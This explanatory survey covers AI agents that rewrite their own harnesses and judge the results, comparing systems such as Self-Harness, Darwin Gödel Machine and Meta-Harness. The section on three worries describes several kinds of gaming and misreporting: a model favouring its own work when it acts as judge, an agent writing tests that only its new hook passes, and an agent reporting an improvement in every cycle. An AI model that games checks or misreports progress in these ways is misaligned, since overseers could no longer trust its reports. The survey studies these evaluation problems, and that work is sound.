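# AI models that design the systems they run in: the risks, and why their improvements are hard to evaluate

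## What does it mean for a model to design the system it runs?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it open files, run programs, look things up, and keep working until it has finished a task. Human engineers wrote the first such software by hand and still write much of it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, sort what followed into generations. At first, engineers read through failed runs and patched the software themselves. Later, programs searched automatically for better prompts and workflows. The newest systems edit the agent's running code, and in some of them the same model edits the code and then runs inside the result. That model may also decide whether the result is better.

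### Weights, harness, agent

A language model is a function that takes text as input and produces text as output. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, determine which outputs are likely for a given input. Training sets the weights, and they normally don't change afterwards. The model has no access to earlier exchanges unless something puts them back into its input. It also can't open a file and can only produce a text request for it.

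*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the external system that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, when checks run, how to recover from failures and when to stop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. In Anthropic's coding assistant, for example, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness, according to the product documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

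*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the same idea as a pair, *A* = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, which the paper, like many others, calls a scaffold. Σ is split further into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The definition leaves out the scratch state that an agent builds up during a task and throws away at the end, so a model that only keeps a temporary note of where the tests are hasn't redesigned the agent. If it saves the note to a file that the harness loads at the start of every future job, it has.

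An agent that fixes bugs in a company's code might have a small harness: a page of instructions, a tool for running shell commands, a tool for editing files, a loop that feeds each result back to the model, and a rule that ends the run when the model reports that it is done. Suppose the agent often reports a fix without having run the tests. Someone could add a line to the instructions requiring a test run, or add a few lines of code that intercept the report, run the tests, and send any failures back to the model. Either change would alter the agent's behavior without changing the model's weights.

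*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) credits SWE-agent, an early coding agent, with first showing empirically that redesigning the interface can substantially improve results without changing the base model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can credit a benchmark score to the weights alone if a new harness changes what the same class of model achieves. Shah and Kathrotia cite comparisons in which one model ran inside several production harnesses. Its typical failures, such as quitting before testing or looping on a failed command, depended on the harness's design rather than the model family, and the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per solved task could vary tenfold.

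### Changing the harness and changing the weights

There are two ways to improve a bug-fixer. One is to collect transcripts of successful repairs and train the model on them, which changes θ but not Σ. The other is to edit the instructions, the tools or the loop, which changes Σ but not θ. Ren and colleagues describe harness edits as usually faster, easier to undo and more dependent on context, while training costs more and changes the model's behaviour across the board. A person can also read a harness edit, since it is a few lines of text or code. Training alters millions or billions of numbers, and no one can tell what effect the changes will have by looking at them.

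A model that designs the system it runs mainly changes the harness and leaves its own weights fixed. This makes the results somewhat easier to interpret. If the model and the scoring stay the same between two versions, a difference in results comes from the harness or from chance, since the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. But the model also keeps its original disposition, so the bug-fixer still makes premature announcements, even though the test hook catches them.

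Each route can feed into the other. *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first has a model rewrite the plan that several copies of it use to divide up a task, with the weights fixed. It then trains the model on transcripts produced under the best plans, after deleting the plans from the prompts, so that the model can behave the same way without them. The harness change thus ends up in the weights, where it is much harder to inspect.

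### Who designs, who runs, who judges

Any such loop has three roles. The *designer* proposes or writes a change to the harness. The *executor* is the model that runs inside the harness and does the tasks. The *judge* is whatever scores the results or decides which changes to keep, and it can be a model, a test suite or a person. Judging can have two parts. In the bug-fixer, a test suite might check whether each repair worked, while a separate rule compares the old harness with the new one and selects which to keep.

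Designing a system and running it take different abilities. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes producing useful harness updates from benefiting from them, and a model could be good at one but not the other.

When the same model is both designer and executor, the same weights are called separately for each role, with different inputs. The designer has no memory of the executor's runs, so it learns about the executor's failures by reading logs, as any other reader would.

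Suppose first that everyone is different. Model A fixes bugs, model B reads A's failed runs and writes the test hook, and a hidden test suite written by the company's engineers determines whether the hook stays. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI*, use this arrangement in their main experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol builds harnesses for three other models, and the benchmarks' own scoring procedures do the judging. The designer there may alter seven kinds of component:

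- instructions
- memory
- the selection of past history the executor sees
- tools composed from existing ones
- control of the execution phases
- checks and recovery
- the starting workspace

It may not touch the underlying tools, the executor's budget or the scoring rules.

In *same-model design*, A does B's job. A reads the logs of its own failed repairs and writes the hook itself, and the engineers still make the final judgment with their hidden tests. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this design with a fixed evaluator separate from the model. In that study, the model works under the same harness it is revising, so a bug-fixer with a clumsy file-editing tool would have to use that tool to repair it.

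In another overlap, A is still the executor, but B both writes the hook and judges it, by comparing A's repairs from before and after the change and picking the better set. This is tempting wherever no test suite exists, for instance if the company wants patches that are easy to maintain. A's repairs are then judged by a different model, but B is the only judge of its own harness. If B's standard for a maintainable patch is odd, B can write that standard into A's instructions and then favor the repairs that follow it.

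Finally, A can do every job itself, fixing the bugs, rewriting the harness and choosing between the old and new versions. It still gets some outside evidence, because a broken program will crash even if the model thinks it is good. But the same weights that produce the work also judge its quality. Lee and colleagues choose this arrangement deliberately, arguing that the output of open-ended research may exceed what human experts can reliably assess, which leaves the model as the best judge available. They use two outside models for the final measurement and keep those judgements out of the loop. However, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that one of those two models also generated the study's synthetic tasks.

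Real systems don't always fit into just one of these categories. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own source code without using task scores to choose among changes. Fixed scripts check that each new version compiles and runs, but the model decides which ideas go forward based on its own reading of the code. The changes are therefore still judged, and the model that designs them judges most of what matters.

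### What "self-referential" means

Papers often call these systems self-referential, which does not imply that they are self-aware. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system that can analyse, modify and evaluate itself. How much of itself the system can modify is important.

Suppose the bug-fixer's designer has a standing instruction to read the latest failures and propose one change. If the designer can edit the test hook but not this instruction, the agent may get better at fixing bugs while the method for improving it stays the same. A second designer could revise the first, but then the second designer's method could not be revised, and adding a third would repeat the problem. *Hyperagents* avoids this by combining the part that does the tasks and the part that makes the changes into a single editable program. The standing instruction can then be revised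 too. It might come to include a record of which past changes helped, which would affect every later redesign.

Coding agents are a special case because rewriting a harness is a coding task. An agent that gets better at fixing other people's code may therefore get better at fixing its own. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with poetry, since learning to write better poems would not teach an agent to modify its own software.

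Self-reference is also a matter of degree. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the theoretical extreme, the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it can prove that the change is beneficial. *Hyperagents* stops well short of that because the weights, the evaluation procedure and the rule for choosing which version to build on all stay fixed in its main experiments.

### Three worries and a reason for optimism

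The first worry is that a model judging harnesses may rate its own above an equally good one from elsewhere, a tendency known as *self-preference*. The model might prefer work that resembles what it would have written, or it might judge work more leniently when the context labels it as the model's own. Removing the label would help only in the second case. For the bug-fixer, either bias would mean that a mediocre hook survives because the model that designed it also judged it.

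Shared blind spots are another problem. Even an impartial judge can still miss an error if it would have made the same one. Lee and colleagues say that generation, evaluation and revision in their own arrangement share one learned prior, so feedback from the model to itself can reinforce mistakes instead of correcting them. If a model misunderstands how a date library treats time zones, it may write a wrong repair as executor, write a check with the same misunderstanding as designer, and approve both as judge. If two reviewers each miss one faulty patch in ten, and their misses are independent, both miss about one in a hundred. If they miss exactly the same patches, the pair still lets through one in ten, and the second review catches no additional faults.

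The third worry is that when whoever claims an improvement also supplies the evidence for it, that evidence may show very little, even if all of it is true. The bug-fixer might write a new hook and then write tests for only the cases the hook handles, so the tests pass and the score goes up. A self-report can be even weaker evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) includes a set-up in which the agent's own report determined whether a change was accepted. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, so every change was accepted. This is only one experimental set-up, but any claim that would be made whether or not the system had improved carries no information about whether it did. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes the quality of the evaluator as the limit on any self-improvement loop, which is why it matters so much who does the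 evaluating.

A competing hypothesis, which deserves equal consideration, is that a model may be the best designer for itself because its proposals fit its own behaviour better than another designer's would. Models differ in how they use tools and where they go wrong, so a harness that suits one can hamper another. In the *Self-Harness* experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same minimal harness and let each revise it. MiniMax M2.5's changes made it create required files earlier and cut short unproductive runs of tool calls. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's changes made it check dependencies in advance and stop repeating failed commands. GLM-5's main changes preserved environment settings between shell commands and made it move sooner from exploring to building. An outside designer may also be expensive or badly matched to the model's failures, and there may be no stronger designer for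 the most capable model.

Those tailored edits are suggestive, but they don't establish self-knowledge. The evaluation system had already grouped the failures and given the designer a structured summary, which another model could have read. The edits do support the idea that a harness should fit its model, but they don't show who would fit it best. The finding that Shah and Kathrotia cite about production harnesses is also some evidence against the hypothesis. If typical failures depend more on the harness than on the model, a model has fewer habits of its own to know about.

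The optimistic hypothesis and the worries can all be true, since they concern different pairs of jobs. Any advantage from self-knowledge would arise when the same model is both designer and executor, whereas favouritism requires a judge with a stake in the work. Letting a model design its own system while something else judges the result might therefore keep much of any benefit while reducing the risk of favouritism. To test whether self-knowledge helps, one could give the same failure logs to the executor's own model and to a different model of similar ability, then compare the harnesses they write.

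## How do systems that redesign themselves work?

The Gödel machine needs a proof before every rewrite of its code, and nobody can supply one for an agent built on a language model. More recent systems still edit themselves, but replace the proof with a score on test tasks. They differ in what the designer reads, what it may edit, who does the scoring and which versions are kept. They also differ in whether the model that makes the edits also runs inside the result, a difference that the term "self-improving" tends to obscure.

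### From proof to score

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts the machine off with a program for dealing with its environment, which may be quite bad, and a proof searcher. The machine also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever anyone knows about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

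*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The proof searcher searches through pairs, each containing a program that would rewrite the machine's code and a candidate proof that running that program now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds a valid proof, the machine runs the program, which may replace any of the code, including the proof searcher.

The proof has to show that making the present rewrite is better than waiting, because if the machine leaves its code alone, the searcher keeps running and might find a better rewrite later. That is why Schmidhuber can call the accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms, its resources and its initial search strategy. But the machine must pass over every improvement it can't prove. Some can't be proved even in principle, since by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent formal system that includes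 arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others would take longer to prove than the machine has.

Suppose the proposed rewrite of the bug-fixing agent is the hook that runs the tests before the agent can report success. Proving that the hook helps would require axioms that predict what the language model will write in response to failed tests on jobs it hasn't yet been given. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, using the example of a testing tool that suits one set-up but confuses an agent in another. Instead of seeking a proof, they build the modified agent and measure its performance on a benchmark.

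Trial and error of this kind is older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace one version to Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s, in which a learner could undo changes to its policy so that its long-term reward kept accelerating. They also describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that generated and tested its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a human user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

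Scores provide weaker guarantees than proofs. A proof covers every situation that the axioms allow, whereas a score covers only the tasks that were run, and it is noisy even on those. An agent that really solves 40% of tasks will, on a sample of 50, score 32% or lower or 48% or higher about three times in ten. A score also measures only a change's immediate effect, not whether it will make later improvements easier or harder. And the benchmark is a proxy for what people want from the agent. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding, and hence a better ability to self-modify.

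(The original guarantee had a condition of its own, of course. If someone writes the wrong utility function into the axioms, the machine can prove, correctly, that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.)

### Designers that stay outside the loop

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a system in which a model designs agents but the designer stays unchanged. The algorithm, Meta Agent Search, keeps an archive of agents, each stored as code with its score. The archive usually starts with hand-written designs, such as one that tells the model to reason step by step before answering. In each round, the designer reads the archive, describes a new idea in words and implements it as a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. It reviews its draft twice for novelty. The algorithm then runs the new agent on validation tasks, gives the designer up to five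 chances to fix errors, and adds the agent to the archive regardless of how well it did.

Keeping the weak designs turned out to be useful in one experiment, which used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grid patterns. GPT-4 designed the agents, and GPT-3.5 did the puzzles to save money. The best agent had an elaborate feedback step, which Hu and colleagues traced to ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. None of those ideas had scored well when it first appeared. On other benchmarks, the discovered agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100 in reading comprehension and by 14.4% in mathematics.

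*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the designer far more to read. The designer is Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. It has a folder for every earlier harness, containing the source code, the scores and the full logs from each task, and it searches these with ordinary command-line tools. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. It then writes new harnesses, each a single Python file that controls prompts, retrieval, memory and the order of operations. The loop scores them on a set of search tasks and stores their code, scores and logs. When there are two goals, such as accuracy and cost, the loop returns each harness that no other beats on one goal without doing worse on the other.

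The full logs made a large difference. On a text-classification problem, a designer that saw only code and scores reached a best accuracy of 41.3% on the search tasks. Adding model-written summaries gave 38.7%, and access to the raw logs gave 56.7%. Another run suggests why. Two early candidates each combined a structural fix with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than before. The scores alone would have looked like evidence against the structural fixes, but the designer guessed that the shared prompt was to blame and separated the two kinds of change. It later moved to a safer addition, which became the run's best candidate.

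For text classification, the executor was GPT-OSS-120B, a different model from the designer. On test tasks that the search had not used, the discovered harness reached 48.6%, against 40.9% for ACE, the strongest hand-designed competitor. Opus 4.6 served as both designer and executor only on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. The new harness passed 76.4% of them, about one and a half tasks more than the 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-built harnesses from which the search had started. The same 89 tasks also guided the search, so the only result with a shared designer and executor has no separate test set. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice on the benchmark, and they checked the harness for leaked task-specific text. Even in this case, Opus did its design work inside Claude Code, which the loop never changed.

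### Designers that revise themselves

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, opened the designing program itself to revision. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, begin with an "improver", a program *I* that takes a scoring function *u*, a starting solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns what should be a better solution:

*s′* = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)

The first improver just asks the model for several candidates and returns the one with the highest score. But an improver is also a piece of code, so it can be the starting solution. All that is missing is a way to score improvers, and for this Zelikman and colleagues use the average score of the solutions an improver produces across a set of tasks *D*:

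*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

In every round the current improver works on its own source code:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

GPT-4 rewrote the code that prompts GPT-4 for ideas. Some of its versions used beam search, which keeps several promising candidates and develops each of them. Others used genetic algorithms or simulated annealing.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden subset of the bits determines each string's label, some of the given labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings. Average performance on unseen instances rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model. An improver that GPT-4 had developed on this puzzle also beat the original improver on five other tasks. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on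 an assignment problem.

The weaker models' failure dates from 2023 and is little evidence of what current models can do, but it does show a weakness of this particular loop. No rule outside the improver compares the new version with the old one before the new one takes over, so a bad version can go on to produce the next one. Zelikman and colleagues also found that it matters where the rules are written. They first put the budget for model calls in the improver's prompt, and later versions deleted it. They then stated the limits in the description of the scoring function, which the improver receives but doesn't rewrite.

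STOP's improver has no job except improving things. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that edits the code also does ordinary software work. The loop starts with one simple coding agent that has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few descendants so far.
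2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature.
3. The parent implements that feature in its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks, first ten and then more if it can still edit code.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

Over 80 rounds, performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software projects and the projects' tests check the repairs. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained a tool for editing specific passages instead of whole files, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and uses a model to choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, the gains tapered off early. A version that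 kept no archive and always built on its latest agent also did worse. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The agents cannot change the parent selection process, the archive, or the benchmark. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that edits made only to raise a benchmark score can introduce unintended behavior.

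A successor keeps the archive but changes the evidence behind each edit. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier systems usually showed the editing agent a single failed run. Their system can also compare one agent's runs on two tasks, or the runs of two agents from different lines of descent on the same task. Suppose the bug-fixer fails a job that required finding a file, editing it and running the tests, any of which might be at fault. If it also fails a second job that shares only the test-running step, that step is more likely to be the cause. Liu and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model and provided the comparisons are sound, that narrowing the possible causes in this way makes an edit more likely to repair a real defect. On Polyglot, changes to the harness alone raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

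### One fixed model and a fixed evaluator

Self-Harness is the cleanest case of a model designing the system it runs in. It keeps the model, tools, budget and evaluator constant, and lets the model edit a single file that configures its harness.

The tasks are first split into two sets. The model attempts the "held-in" set under its current harness, and the benchmark's checker passes or fails each attempt. The evaluation system then labels each failure with the reason the checker gave, how the agent's behavior contributed, and the general habit behind it, and groups failures with identical labels. The model receives a description of these groups, along with behaviors worth preserving and a record of earlier edits. It then proposes several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one kind of failure.

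Every edited harness then runs on both the held-in tasks and a "held-out" group whose logs the designer never sees. If Δ is the change in the number of tasks passed, the loop accepts an edit only when

Δ(held-in) ≥ 0, Δ(held-out) ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

An edit fails this test if it adds ten solved tasks in one group but loses one in the other. The loop merges the accepted edits into the next harness and starts again.

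All three models improved on all three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AppWorld, which tests work across several applications, where GLM-5's pass rate rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. GLM-5 gained least on SWE-bench Verified, rising from 52.0% to 55.5%. Even Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which initially passed only 18.0% of its command-line tasks, reached 36.7%. So a model doesn't need to be good at the tasks to write edits that help it with them, at least when it gets an organized account of its failures and a gate removes harmful edits.

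The held-out scores are weaker evidence than the name suggests because they are used to decide which edits to keep, even though the designer can't see the tasks. That makes them part of the *development score*, the score a loop uses to choose among changes, so they can't also serve as an *audit*, an evaluation that played no part in the choosing. The acceptance rule also almost guarantees that neither group of tasks ends up with a lower score. GLM-5's held-out score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, but it attempted 33 tasks twice each, so the gain is one additional success in 66 attempts.

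Zhang and colleagues deliberately give the designer grouped evidence instead of raw logs, but raw logs beat summaries by a wide margin in the Meta-Harness comparison. Summaries may work when they group failures across many tasks, or raw logs may be better only for a designer as strong as Opus 4.6. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether either explanation is right.

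### One model in every role

Multi-Agent Self-Supervision uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, for everything inside the loop, including the judging. The tasks are small research projects, such as backtesting a trading strategy. The model rewrites a plan that specifies what each of its copies should do, what each must report back and in which order they work. The tools and memory stay fixed.

In each round, the model carries out the project under the current plan and compares the resulting files with the best set so far. If it prefers the new files, the new plan becomes the best so far. Either way, it adds its critique to a history and uses that history to write the next plan. Once the plans have settled, the model runs each project 18 times, compares the results in pairs, and trains on up to 15 of the best runs per project. The retrained model then takes over all the roles, and the cycle repeats.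 A mistaken preference can therefore lead the model to select the wrong plan, write the next plan in the wrong direction, and train on the wrong runs.

For the final measurement, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the retrained model with the original on three new projects. The retrained model won 53.9% of the comparisons after one cycle, where 50% would mean no change, and 69.9% after two. Its own verdicts also matched those of the two outside models more often, up from 73% to 93%, even though the training data contained no judging. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which uses automatic checks, its score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, about as much as scores ordinarily vary between runs. The clearest gains are on open-ended work, where measurement depends most on other models' judgments.

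In another experiment, the original model remained the executor throughout. Using GPT-5.5 only as the judge helped less than using it as both judge and designer. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that proposing good plans is the tighter bottleneck in the loop.

### Which model did which job

The table shows the judge used inside each loop and omits any outside evaluation at the end. For Meta Agent Search, the models listed are from the ARC experiment, but the result is from a different benchmark.

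| System | Designer | Executor | Judge | What may change | Headline result and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, by Hu and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Score on validation tasks | The agent's code | 13.6 points above the best hand-designed agents in reading comprehension |
| STOP, by Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Fixed scoring function | The improver's code | 75.1% on 3-SAT; 21.2% with the original improver |
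| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified, by Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the code edits | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Benchmark tests | The agent's own code | 50.0%; 20.0% for the starting agent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the code edits | o3-mini | Benchmark tests | The agent's own code | 30.7%; 14.2% for the starting agent |
| Meta-Harness on text classification, by Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | Score on search tasks | A one-file harness | 48.6%; 40.9% for ACE |
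| Meta-Harness on TerminalBench-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Score on the 89 benchmark tasks | The harness code | 76.4%; 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA |
| Self-Harness, by Zhang and colleagues | MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B or GLM-5 | Same as designer | Benchmark checkers and a fixed acceptance rule | One configuration file | 85.0% for GLM-5 on AppWorld; 44.4% with the minimal harness |
| Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, by Lee and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | The written plan, then the weights | 69.9% of comparisons won against the original model |

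The word "self" can easily mislead, as the two Darwin Gödel Machine rows show. Zhang and colleagues present both runs as self-improvement, and in both the agent does change its own code. But on Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and o3-mini attempted the benchmark tasks. Zhang and colleagues expected better scores to lead to better edits because editing an agent is itself a coding task. In this run, however, the scores measured o3-mini's coding, and they were connected to Claude's editing only through the harness that both models used.

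The last column also needs careful reading because the baselines differ so much. Self-Harness starts from a short prompt and basic file and shell tools, and the Darwin Gödel Machine starts from an agent with two tools, so both had obvious things to add. The margins are smaller against harnesses that people had worked on for a long time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent roughly matched the strongest open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On TerminalBench-2 with Opus 4.6, the Meta-Harness result ranked second, behind a hand-built harness whose reported score of 81.8% Lee and colleagues could not reproduce from its public code.

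## Does a model design better for itself than for another model?

Self-Harness and similar systems show that a model can write harnesses that improve its own results, but not that it designs better for itself than for another model. If a model raises its own score by 12 points, the reason may be that it predicts its own behavior well, that it designs well for any executor, or that its first harness was so bare that any designer would have improved it.

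### What a model might know about itself

A model might design better for itself because it may be better at predicting its own behavior. Suppose the designer of the bug-fixing agent wants to add the instruction "run the tests before reporting success". The executor might run the whole test suite, run only the quickest test, or lose track of the instruction after forty steps, and the designer has to guess which. A designer with the same weights as the executor could ask itself how it would respond, and the weights that produce its answer would also produce the executor's behavior. A different model would have to base its guess on the executor's record alone.

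A model and an equally skilled outsider can both read the logs of the model's past failures, so the model has an advantage in designing its own system only if it can predict its own behavior better than those logs alone allow.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favor a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first one's actual behavior and asked it the same questions. The first model predicted itself better on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones or on tasks unlike those in training. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald tested whether a model's stated judgments about sentences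 matched its own internal word probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. Across 21 open-weight models, they found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own probabilities.

These studies used models that are now old, and they tested only short outputs. A harness designer has to predict a long run, in which every tool result affects the next step. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one Qwen model made such predictions while designing harnesses for another. With each edit, the designer named the failing tasks it expected to fix. Only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next run. Repeating the measurement with a model designing for itself would test fairly directly whether self-knowledge helps here.

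Diagnosing failures is also hard. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted a single fault into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. They asked a model other than the executor to find the fault by reading the log. The model listed the right kind of fault for 98.7% of the 1,354 logs, but named the exact step for only 36.9%. A designer with better information could do much better at locating the fault.

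Wang and colleagues also give a theorem that helps to state what "better information" would mean. Say a tool call failed because of either a timeout or bad arguments, and each cause needs a different repair. Let λ be the prior probability of a timeout. Let β₀ measure how much the evidence overlaps under the two causes: it is 1 if the logs look equally likely either way and 0 if they settle the matter. Then, however cleverly a designer rereads the evidence it already has,

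P(wrong repair) ≥ λ(1 − λ)β₀²

With even odds and an overlap of 0.8, the designer picks the wrong repair at least 16% of the time. Real self-knowledge would add evidence and reduce the overlap. For instance, a model might know that it tends to get a particular tool's arguments wrong.

But a test run would also reduce the overlap, and any designer can request one. Test runs seem to help a lot. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues let the designer rewrite its own working tools as well as the executor's harness. When the designer couldn't try out a draft before submitting it, its final harness solved 31.8% of unseen software repairs, slightly worse than the 34.0% it had started from. When it could, its final harness solved 41.1%. Each result comes from a single design run. If tests are easy to run, self-knowledge may add little, because the designer can test a draft instead of guessing how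 well it will work.

### One model as designer and executor

Qian and colleagues report the most striking gains from a model that designs for itself. Their designer builds a new harness for every task instead of refining a single one, but it carries over a set of design principles, which they call meta-skills. Each has three parts: *when* an executor needs support, what the harness should *provide*, and how the executor should *use* it. In one example, a file changes after the executor has checked it. The harness should track file versions and offer a fresh check, and the executor should look at the current result before submitting.

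The designer starts with no principles. It builds harnesses for development tasks, which make up about a tenth of each benchmark, and reads the records of how the executor used them. After each task, it may add one principle, revise one, or leave them all unchanged. After two passes through the development tasks, Qian and colleagues freeze the principles and test on the remaining tasks. Of these, 95 come from Harness-Bench, which covers office-like and technical workflows, and 292 come from NewtonBench, where agents run simulated experiments to discover a physical law.

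In the main experiments, GPT-5.6-Sol designed harnesses for three other models. Their average score was 51.40% in the bare environment, 56.36% with harnesses that GPT-5.6-Sol built without any principles, and 65.31% with harnesses it built using the principles. When the models received the same principles as written advice, the average was only 53.29%. The principles evidently helped most once a designer had turned them into working tools and checks.

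In three more settings, the same model, either Gemini-3.6-Flash or Gemini-3.1-Pro, filled both roles. The learned principles added 18.71 points on average over harnesses that the model built without them, about twice the 8.95-point gain in the main experiments. The larger gain does not necessarily come from the model's knowledge of itself.

The 18.71-point difference doesn't show that a model designs better for itself than for another model. The designer and executor are the same model on both sides of the comparison, so that match can't explain the difference. The two sides differ in whether the designer had learned anything from the development tasks.

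Comparing 18.71 with 8.95 doesn't settle the question either, because the models differ. Gemini-3.6-Flash also gained a lot when GPT-5.6-Sol was the designer. The principles added 14.52 points on Harness-Bench and 12.68 on NewtonBench, the highest average gain of the three executors. Much of the apparent bonus from self-design may therefore come from this model benefiting from a better harness, whoever builds it. The rest could come from the weaker starting point. A harness that fails to load scores zero, so a designer that often builds broken harnesses at first can gain many points by learning to build working ones.

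The content of the lessons also suggests that the benefit doesn't come from self-knowledge. In the worked cases that Qian and colleagues describe, the principles include keeping raw measurements when a calculation fails and reserving some of the budget for submitting an answer, which would help most agents. On NewtonBench, with GPT-5.6-Sol as designer, the principles cut the number of runs with no valid submission from 394 to 254 out of 876 and raised the number of correct laws from 439 to 535. The executors finished their work more often, and failing to finish is a general problem rather than one specific to a single model.

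Qian and colleagues also gave one designer's principles to another, with Qwen3.8-Flash always as the executor. The principles that GPT-5.6-Sol had learned from this executor added 13.36 points on NewtonBench when GPT-5.6-Sol used them. When Gemini-3.1-Pro used them instead, the score fell by 4.45 points on NewtonBench and rose by 2.72 on Harness-Bench. The confidence intervals for both changes include zero, so the principles may have helped, hurt or made no difference. Gemini-3.1-Pro did better with principles it had learned itself, by 3.69 points on Harness-Bench and 9.93 on NewtonBench. Principles may therefore work better when the designer that uses them also wrote them. But the executor was always a different model from the designer, so this comparison doesn't show whether a model designs better for itself.

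Gemini-3.1-Pro was also tested with principles that GPT-5.6-Sol had learned from a different executor, Gemini-3.6-Flash. These raised its NewtonBench score by 5.48 points, whereas the principles learned from Gemini-3.1-Pro itself had lowered it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a close fit between principles and executor helped. The principles learned from Gemini-3.6-Flash may happen to be more useful, or the difference may be noise.

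The results may reflect noise, because Qian and colleagues ran each test task once per condition, and their intervals cover variation between tasks but not between repeated runs or repeated rounds of learning. Learning was also erratic. On NewtonBench, the first pass through the development tasks changed scores by less than 1.1 points for the two executors they tracked, and the second added 13.01 and 12.33 points. On Harness-Bench, the second pass lowered Qwen's score by 4.06 points. The study also used only one main designer and two benchmarks, and the executor's budget excludes the resources used to build the harnesses.

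Models other than Gemini also gain from designing for themselves. In *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a designer proposes two edits for each task, one aimed at general working habits and one at the subject matter. The executor attempts the task with each edit, and the designer merges the changes that seem to have helped, without access to correct answers. All five models tested, each designing for itself, improved on all three sets of professional tasks. Claude Opus 5 gained between 3.0 and 5.5 points, and GLM-5 gained 13.7 points on a benchmark of legal work.

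Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger designer, also designed for GLM-5 on the legal benchmark. It added 11.8 points with a smaller search budget than GLM-5 had, and 18.5 points with a larger one. GLM-5's own result falls between the two, about where one might expect another model's result to fall with the same budget as GLM-5.

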